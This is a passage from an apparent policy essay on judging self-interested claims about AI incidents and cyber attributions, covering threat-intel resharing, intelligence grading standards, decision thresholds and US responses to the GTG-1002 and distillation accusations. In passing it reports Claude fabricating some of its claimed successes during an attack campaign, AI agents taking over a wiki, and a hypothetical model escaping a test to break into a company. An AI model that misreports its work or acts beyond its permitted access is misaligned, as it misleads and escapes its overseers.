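Some files led back to the platform where they started. In one case, a platform ran the program, an outside system apparently in Germany ran the file the program had left behind, and a later file in the chain came back to the platform. The researchers' domain then ended up on a blocklist, and its registrar suspended it. Anyone who looked up the domain afterwards could have found several organisations treating it as malicious because of one harmless file.

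Vendors can also make the same mistake without copying one another. In a later test, the researchers took WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files, and packed it, compressing and encrypting it as malware writers often do. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 detectors on VirusTotal flagged it as malicious, depending on which vendor the researchers had sent it to. Galloway and colleagues attributed this to the packing. Some detectors may have copied others' verdicts, but many could have applied the same crude rule separately. In either case, once 30 detectors have flagged a program, the 31st is likely to flag it whether or not it is harmful, so its verdict adds very little evidence.

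These results fit the tiny overlap Bouwman and colleagues found between two vendors' paid feeds. Most vendors keep what they extract to themselves, and much of what spreads passes through a few hubs. When two vendors list the same address, there is a fair chance both got it from the same hub.

Galloway and colleagues tracked technical traces and didn't measure how attributions spread. They warn that vendors' habit of resharing labels "can create the illusion of consensus". Attributions may well have the same problem, and they are harder to trace because a report that blames China has no watermark to follow. The Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) argues for recording provenance, meaning where each piece of intelligence came from. In a report on an AI incident, this could be as simple as separating what the company found in its own logs from what the FBI or another company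 told it.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Another way to deal with interested sources is to let them argue. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when this works. In their model, the parties can leave things out but can't lie, because a listener could catch and punish a lie.

Under that rule, a sceptical listener may not need rivals. Imagine a company that knows how many of ten safety tests its product passed. A sceptical buyer interprets vagueness in the worst possible way, so if the company says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six. A company whose product passed eight therefore has a reason to say eight. The same is true of other scores, so eventually every company reveals its own. This works only if the buyer knows that the company has the results and knows which way it would like to mislead.

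Even someone who believes whatever they hear can reach the right decision if, whenever they are about to make a mistake, some well-informed party would prefer the right decision and can prove the missing facts. This requires the competing parties' interests to be sufficiently opposed, because competition won't correct a mistake that benefits them all.

Rivals did much to correct China's first Volt Typhoon report. CVERC based its argument on VirusTotal records and other companies' research, so those companies could explain what was wrong with it. The conditions for this kind of correction mostly don't hold for Anthropic's GTG-1002 report. A competitor might want to show that Anthropic had exaggerated, but it doesn't have the conversation logs. Outsiders would also struggle to catch a false statement about private logs, so the assumption that nobody lies is doubtful too.

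Scepticism about omissions doesn't work well either. Anthropic has said that it has further evidence against China that it can't discuss. That evidence may be strong, since companies have legitimate reasons to keep good evidence secret, though a strict reader of Milgrom and Roberts would assume it is weak. A more reasonable rule is to count an omission against a claim when disclosing the missing detail would have done little harm. For example, Anthropic said that the hackers stopped work for a Chinese holiday but didn't say which one, and it is hard to see what naming it would have given away.

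Competitors can also share an interest in exaggerating. AI developers compete for customers, but they all benefit when investors believe AI models are extraordinarily capable, and security vendors all benefit when customers fear sophisticated attackers. Goldman worries about this kind of bias in research, where a whole field may overstate its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Novices have trouble detecting this bias because the other experts they might consult share it.

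The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude come closest to the rivals in the model, since they have opposing interests and their own records. But a company could hardly prove that it didn't copy Claude without revealing how it trained its models.

### What a non-expert can check

Goldman's main question was how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

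- the arguments that each expert makes;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts, including formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Someone who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and another doesn't. Goldman considers this a reasonable, though fallible, sign of expertise. Private evidence makes it much less useful, because an expert can answer any objection with "we have further evidence we can't discuss", which no critic can rebut. Agreement from other experts doesn't help much either if they have read only the public report.

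An appraisal is more useful when the appraiser has seen the private evidence, as METR did at OpenAI. The reader must then decide how much to trust the appraiser, which is often easier because METR publishes its terms of access and conflicts of interest.

Interests are often the easiest of the five to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference may arise because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, a reader learns little when one more company-sponsored study avoids an unfavourable conclusion, since 19 out of 20 do.

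Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can use them because some claims that only an expert can make today are ones anyone can check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, in April 2130. Only astronomers can work that out now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether they were right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't.

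Cyberattack attributions are seldom clearly proved right or wrong. The closest equivalents are detailed criminal charges, such as those that supported CrowdStrike's attribution of the Democratic National Committee hack and contradicted Norse's attribution of the Sony hack. Claims about AI incidents have an even shorter track record. Outsiders can already check some of Anthropic's recent claims, including the domains and server addresses in its September report. If these turn out to be right, that is a fairly weak reason to trust the company's other claims, since any organisation is likely to be more careful about claims that outsiders can check.

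*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments in such cases. It may be right about the hardest cases. When a claim depends on private evidence and the claimant has a strong interest in being believed and no track record, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is reasonable for a reader to barely change their mind.

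### Admissions against interest

People seldom invent facts that make them look bad, which is why courts give special treatment to statements against the speaker's interest. Such statements can be strong evidence even though companies hide many of their failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would report serious misbehaviour by its model 20% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it hadn't. The developer would stay silent about most incidents, but a report from it would have a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to raise a belief from 30% to about 90%.

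However, an AI developer's confession can serve as advertising, because a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company sounds very capable as well as dangerous. If this incentive raised the chance of a false or heavily exaggerated report from 1% to 5%, the ratio would fall to 4 and the belief would reach only 63%. A developer that wants stricter regulation may also benefit from giving legislators a frightening example.

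The best approach is to ask how much each detail hurts the company. Anthropic's account of its four incidents includes a configuration mistake, an incomplete first search and a partly withdrawn explanation. None of this makes Claude look clever, so it is very believable. The admission that Claude made up some of its successes during the GTG-1002 campaign is believable for the same reason. But the estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team makes the model look powerful, so it needs support from other sources.

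A reader can also believe a company's admission without giving the same credit to reassurances that come with it. Anthropic revealed four incidents against its own interest, but it had a strong interest in adding that a wider search had found nothing else of similar severity.

The timing of a confirmation also affects what it is evidence for. The day after outsiders reported the takeover, OpenAI confirmed that the agents on the German wiki were its own. The confirmation settles who owned the agents, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI discloses such incidents willingly, because by then a denial might have damaged the company more than the truth.

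### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence agencies have dealt with self-interested and unreliable sources for much longer than AI researchers have. One of their tools is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. It has one grade for the source and another for the information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
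|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Today SANS, the security training company, recommends the system to cyber threat analysts. It encourages them to judge a source separately from what it says, because a good source can pass on something doubtful and an unreliable one is sometimes right. In an older version of the system, only information that other sources had confirmed could get a 1, the top grade.

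A single letter grade for a source is too crude for most AI incident claims, though. Anthropic might deserve an A or B for claims about what somebody typed into Claude, and perhaps a C for claims about which government employed them. The code also doesn't record where a source got its information, so two reports graded B2 could both be based on the same file.

The information grade can also lead to double counting. Analysts usually base it partly on whether a report fits what they already believe, so a colleague who combines the grade with those same beliefs counts them twice.

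Research on how people use the code is discouraging. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests they let their opinion of the source determine the grade for the information. In a 1975 US Army experiment, captains read reports with different grades and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also estimated a probability for each combination of grades. In a third of cases, their probabilities contradicted their earlier choice or didn't favour either camp.

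In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts compared the extreme combinations A5 (a completely reliable source with improbable information) and E1 (an unreliable source with completely credible information). They rated E1 as more likely to be accurate but A5 as more trustworthy. So analysts may rank the same two reports in opposite orders depending on the wording of the question. When 175 members of the public did the same task, they also rated A5 as more trustworthy but didn't clearly favour either on accuracy.

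Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such grading methods mask analysts' subjectivity more than they guide it, and propose replacing the rigid scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context. For an AI incident, a reader would probably learn more from a sentence such as "the company has the logs but is guessing about the sponsor" than from "B3".

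### Separating likelihood from confidence

US intelligence agencies follow a directive called ICD 203, which sets standards for their written analysis. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives the wording that they must use for probabilities:

| Term | Probability | From the invented example |
|---|---|---|
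| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 17%, after a careful vendor's silence |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 39%, after an interested vendor's report |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | 63%, after a careful vendor's report |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 87%, after two independent reports |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

(Analysts may also use an equivalent set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely".)

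Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Two analysts might both put the chance that a state was responsible at 63%, one after studying a vendor's record over hundreds of cases and the other after guessing. The one who guessed should be less confident and should expect to change the estimate more when new information arrives. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

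A vendor that attributes an attack "with high confidence" usually gives only one of the two, and readers can't tell which.

Other rules in ICD 203 would improve incident reports. They require analysts to describe a source's possible bias and motivation, distinguish evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and explain any change from an earlier judgment. Under the last rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it changed its description of GTG-1002 from "state-sponsored" to "suspected state-sponsored".

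In a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, reported that ICD 203 had never defined confidence levels. Most US intelligence agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All put the most emphasis on the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default.

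Likelihood and confidence also can't be completely separate. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in this judgment. This makes no sense, because nobody should be almost certain of a judgment they have a poor basis for. The rule about putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences began as guidance in 2013, after senior officials complained that they couldn't understand the agencies' assessments. According to the National Intelligence University, adding the rule to ICD 203 in 2015 did not end the confusion. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* lists a further revision in June 2023.

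It is also hard to tell how well a report follows the standards. Researchers asked trained raters to score hypothetical reports against them and found that individual raters' scores were unreliable. Combined scores were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a report was correct, because an attribution could describe its sources, list the alternatives and state its confidence properly but still name the wrong country. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) treats following the standards, being accurate and helping a decision-maker as three separate tests, none of them perfect.

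## What should a government do on the strength of one report?

A government often has to respond to a report before anyone can confirm it. It can be reasonable to warn possible victims about an attack that probably never happened, because a needless warning does little harm. The same evidence wouldn't justify cutting a foreign company off from American technology. As a rule, a government should require stronger evidence the more harm a mistake would do and the harder the action would be to reverse.

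This rule leaves out the cost of doing nothing, which a short calculation can include. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, A the harm from acting on a false claim, and W the harm from failing to act on a true one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × W, so acting is better when

p > A / (A + W)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless warning does 1 unit of harm and failing to give a needed one does 20. The government should issue the warning if the claim is more than 1/21, or about 5%, likely to be true. If punishing an innocent company does 30 units of harm and letting a guilty one off does 10, the government should punish only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. In the earlier example of a vendor accusing a state, one careful report raised the chance of guilt to 63%, which is enough for a warning but not for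 a punishment. A second, independent report raised it to 87%, which is enough for both.

A government can usually also wait and check. Suppose the chance that the company is guilty is 80%. Punishing it immediately has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30, or 6. If a month's investigation would settle the question, and the delay causes a loss of 1 when the company is guilty, waiting has an expected loss of 0.8. But if a guilty company would do 8 worth of damage in that month, the expected loss from waiting is 6.4, and the government should act at once. Acting first also looks better if the government can fully undo the punishment later, because A is then much smaller.

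Officials can only guess at these costs, and they have a reason to underestimate A. The wrongly accused company bears most of that cost, while the public will blame officials for an attack they failed to prevent.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Harm if the claim is false | How easily the government can undo it | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | Wasted work, and less attention to the next warning | Easily, with a correction | A plausible claim with technical details that defenders can use |
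| Demand records | Legal costs and some loss of privacy | Mostly, though officials can't forget what they have read | A plausible claim that the records would help to test |
| Open an inquiry | Staff time, and suspicion of people who did nothing wrong | Fairly easily, if it publishes a clear result | A credible claim of serious harm |
| Name a state | A diplomatic dispute, and doubts about later accusations | Poorly, since few people notice a retraction | Independent evidence about the sponsor, with the main alternatives ruled out |
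| Impose sanctions or export limits | Lost business and possible retaliation | Easily on paper, but with political difficulty | The same standard for each company, which should also get a chance to reply |
| Write a law | Years of rules aimed at the wrong problem | Slowly | Several independent cases, or a gap worth closing even if the claim is false |

Demanding records comes early because it improves the evidence for every later step. A government can ask for information that a newspaper can't get, such as the names of the victims. The demand implies no guilt, and if the claim is wrong, the records may show why.

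Under the last row, some laws can go ahead on weak evidence. Requiring developers to keep logs of serious incidents would be useful whether or not China sponsored the GTG-1002 hackers, but the case for a rule restricting Chinese customers because of GTG-1002 depends much more on that attribution.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. Someone checking the control system's logs found that a user had logged in from a Russian internet address five months before the failure. A state "fusion center", where local and federal officials share intelligence, reported that hackers had got into the system and damaged the pump. The report leaked, and the press described the incident as possibly the first destructive foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

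The log also contained the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped set up the control system. He had been on holiday in Russia with his family that June when the district asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. Nobody phoned him before the center wrote its report, though he later told Wired that a single call would have cleared the matter up. Within two weeks of the report, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security announced they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

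The analysts were right about the Russian address, but they wrongly inferred a hacker from it and then connected the hacker to a pump that failed five months later. They could reasonably have advised other water districts to check their remote logins that same day, but they should have made the phone call before blaming foreign hackers. According to a 2012 Senate investigation, Homeland Security's own intelligence office repeated the story in a report, so officials who read both documents may have thought they had two sources.

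This check was unusually easy because the man whose name was in the log was happy to explain himself. A spy won't do that, but for GTG-1002 a government could call the organisations that Anthropic said it had notified and ask whether they found an intruder at the times in Anthropic's logs. Within days, that would test the claim about successful break-ins, though it would do much less to identify the sponsor.

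### When waiting costs more than a false alarm

Hackers can exploit a flaw widely before an investigation finishes. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited Verizon figures showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks. For flaws on the government's list of those already in use by attackers, mass exploitation could begin in a median of five days. Coates invests in companies that sell defences, but the figures are Verizon's. If officials held back a warning for two weeks while they confirmed who was responsible, many victims could already have lost their data.

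Delay can also make an accusation useless. If the US government had waited for the 2018 criminal charges before blaming Russia for the Democratic National Committee break-in, voters would have learned its view almost two years after the election.

These are good arguments for acting early, but they apply mostly to warnings and to cases with a fixed date. A government that issues a warning whenever a claim is 5% likely to be true could be wrong 19 times out of 20, and defenders would soon stop reading. Each false alarm therefore does more harm than the one before. A government can reduce this problem by making its warnings specific ("block these addresses until Friday") and by announcing when one turns out to be false.

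Officials can often act on the urgent part of a claim before judging the rest. In the GTG-1002 case, they could have shared the attackers' technical traces immediately and taken months to decide whether China was responsible.

### What Congress did with the GTG-1002 report

On November 26, 2025, 13 days after Anthropic published its report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to testify. The letter's twelve footnotes cite only two sources, Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal story from the same day. The committee mentioned that Claude had exaggerated and fabricated some results, but it treated state sponsorship as established, writing that the incident "demonstrates" what such an actor can do with American AI.

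Logan Graham testified in Amodei's place on December 17. The other three witnesses came from Google, a quantum security company and Coates's investment firm, so nobody on the panel could say on the government's behalf whether it agreed with Anthropic. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in his opening statement that he hoped to hear from CISA officials soon.

Dale Strong, a Republican from Alabama, asked what CISA and its parent department can see when attackers misuse AI tools. Graham said he wasn't familiar with that. Another member asked which part of the department to thank for working with Anthropic, and Graham offered to follow up. His answers gave the members no independent reason to believe the attribution. They don't show that the government lacked evidence, though, since Graham runs a testing team and may not deal with those agencies.

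A hearing is a reasonable response to one credible report. Members took a greater risk when they used the report to argue for something harder to reverse. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, cited the GTG-1002 attack as a reason not to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. He may be right about the chips, but the attack is an odd argument for his position because the hackers used an American company's model and didn't need to own any advanced chips. The case for export limits has to rest mainly on what Chinese developers would do with the hardware.

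Some of the other proposals would have made sense even if Anthropic had been wrong about China. Several members and witnesses wanted companies and the government to share information about threats faster, and Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year renewal of the law that protects companies that share such information.

### From company accusations to a sanctions bill

The accusations of model copying led to stronger measures. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February 2026, the same month Anthropic made its first accusations, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act followed on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

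On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of large-scale distillation campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to Silicon Valley's complaints.

Unlike the members of Congress in the GTG-1002 case, Kratsios claimed the government had its own evidence. He wrote in the memo that it had information about the campaigns, and in a post quoted by MeriTalk that "the U.S. has evidence". But readers couldn't examine that evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a legal commentary that favours sanctions, acknowledged that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted.

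The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. A foreign government receiving the warning would need to know whether American intelligence agencies had independently confirmed Anthropic's list or the department had copied it.

The bill itself is more careful than its title, which takes the theft for granted. It would have the government:

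1. assess within 180 days who has extracted capabilities from American models, by what methods and with what help from foreign governments;
2. report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years;
3. publish a list of the attackers;
4. decide by a vote of officials whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

The president could also freeze the attackers' property but wouldn't have to. This sequence is sensible because the evidence comes before the penalty. As Just Security pointed out, the assessment might also settle how much any particular lab depends on distillation, which the companies' disclosures don't establish.

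Under the bill, the government would probably get much of its information from the companies making the accusations. The bill directs officials to consult them and set up a confidential channel for their reports. A government finding could therefore rest on Anthropic's evidence, and readers would count that evidence twice. Officials could prevent this by marking which findings they had confirmed with their own evidence.

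Supporters and critics disagree about what harm a mistake would do. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, thinks existing laws are probably too weak to stop organised copying, but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Companies that rent out computing power worry about the work of screening customers. In China, Fudan University researchers described the distillation accusation as cover for a new round of technology controls. Like Tian Feng's reply, this is an argument about motive.

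The House had not passed the bill by June, when Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to a larger one. The administration also held off on penalties for a while. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over the accusations, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

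Waiting allowed outside evidence to appear. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs in training. Then The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quoted an unnamed person familiar with Zhipu as saying that American companies' safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Zhipu's next large model.

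The two reports make it much more believable that distillation matters to Chinese developers. But they don't show that Alibaba ran 25,000 fake accounts, and a sanction on the company would need evidence specific to it. The Zhipu story also weakens the case for urgency. Just Security had argued that private defences alone couldn't change Chinese labs' incentives, but those defences seem to have slowed at least one lab.

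A US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19. The Business Times said the rule was meant to close a way around export controls, so it isn't clear that the distillation accusations had much to do with it.

### Leaving the accusations to companies

Governments have sometimes preferred to leave accusations to companies. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr weighed this arrangement in Defense One in 2016, when CrowdStrike had blamed Russia for the Democratic National Committee break-in and the US government had not. She thought company reports were useful because they often contained detailed evidence that other researchers could check, and because they showed hackers that someone could trace them.

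Eichensehr worried mainly that companies would set the public's expectations for evidence. She compared this to the "CSI effect", in which television dramas supposedly lead jurors to expect more forensic evidence than real prosecutors have. After the Sony attack, security researchers doubted the FBI's brief explanation for blaming North Korea, and the bureau's director had to give more detail a few weeks later. A government may be unable to match the detail in a vendor's report without exposing its spies. Eichensehr still wanted the US government to make official accusations and support them, partly because governments hadn't agreed on how much evidence an accuser must provide. A UN group that included the United States, Russia and China had concluded in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but it didn't specify how.

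Romanosky saw a diplomatic advantage in private reports. One government can bring up a company's findings in talks with another without seeming aggressive. Companies can also combine information quickly because they have fewer secrecy rules. But if a company's conclusions or timing differ from the government's, the company can weaken the government's position, and a premature accusation can push the government into responding publicly before it is ready.

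AI companies' claims only partly fit these accounts. The first benefit Eichensehr describes depends on evidence that others can check, and Anthropic published no indicators for GTG-1002. AI companies may even create the opposite of a CSI effect. If their claims get the public used to accusations with little evidence, a government can also make one in a short memo and face few questions.

Romanosky's concern about pressure seems well founded, given that Congress took less than two weeks to ask Anthropic's chief executive to testify.

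### Who could supply a second source?

The United States used to review major cyber incidents through the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts whose creation President Biden ordered in 2021. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but it could still get a company's account corrected. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email, and that September Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably got the key. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, when the board was finishing its review.

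In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telecoms companies. A board whose members the government can dismiss so easily may not be able to investigate anything that embarrasses the government.

Others have proposed an international body. Microsoft wanted one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Researchers at RAND wanted to exclude governments. Their version would look more neutral, but it would lose access to the intelligence that may have identified the culprit in cases like Olympic Destroyer. Romanosky suggested that such a body could standardise the names of hacking groups and the wording of confidence levels, which would be useful even if the body never settled a disputed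 case.

Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, also favour an international institution with agreed standards of evidence. Their data show why it is attractive but also why it would be hard to create. As in EuRepoC's data, the United States made the most accusations, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea accounted for 75% of the operations. Those four countries would be reluctant to join a body that seemed likely to confirm the accusations. Eichensehr prefers to keep many accusers even if such a body exists, because they can check one another and may persuade different audiences.

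Neither design would necessarily provide access to a developer's logs. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records in its own field. It lets airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts of a crash but writes the conclusions itself. People suing for damages can't use those conclusions in court, which makes companies less afraid to be frank. An AI equivalent would have examined OpenAI's records from before June 26 whether or not OpenAI agreed. It would still depend on someone reporting the incident, because outsiders can't see a model misbehave inside a company as they can see a plane crash.

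Government AI institutes have the technical staff, but they also have national interests. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad and administers the Entity List. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security. That finding may well be correct, but if CAISI also judged whether DeepSeek had copied Claude, the same department would supply the evidence and decide the penalty. Britain's AI Security Institute has less at stake in that dispute, although Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States. The two institutes could examine the records separately and publish their conclusions on the same day.

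### The White House commitments and three bills

The Trump administration has so far relied on companies to arrange their own second source. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates with the White House on December 3, 2026. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, including ones meant to stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

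Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, much as the plants in Gujarat did. They will also hire them a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check compliance with.

An auditor could still help with incident claims if its contract gave it access to the original records and allowed it to publish what it found. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. His office already requires intelligence analysts to describe their sources and explain changes in their judgments, and the task force could ask auditors to do the same.

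In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter relied partly on that summer's incidents, and many of the details came from the companies. This evidence reasonably supports a law on access, because the incidents companies admitted to are a good reason to look for any they haven't disclosed.

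Three bills before Congress would go further than the White House commitments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in who would collect the evidence:

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
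| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

Government evaluators working inside a company would learn which records exist, so they would know what to ask for after an incident. They would answer to the government instead of a client, so they wouldn't have to worry about losing the next contract. This arrangement would also give one department both the evidence and the power to block a model. Independent organisations could collect the evidence while the government kept the power to block, but a developer that selected or paid those organisations could put pressure on them.

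Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the evaluators are also delayed, the secretary could spend a year and a half with the power to stop a model but little evidence about it beyond what its developer chose to share.
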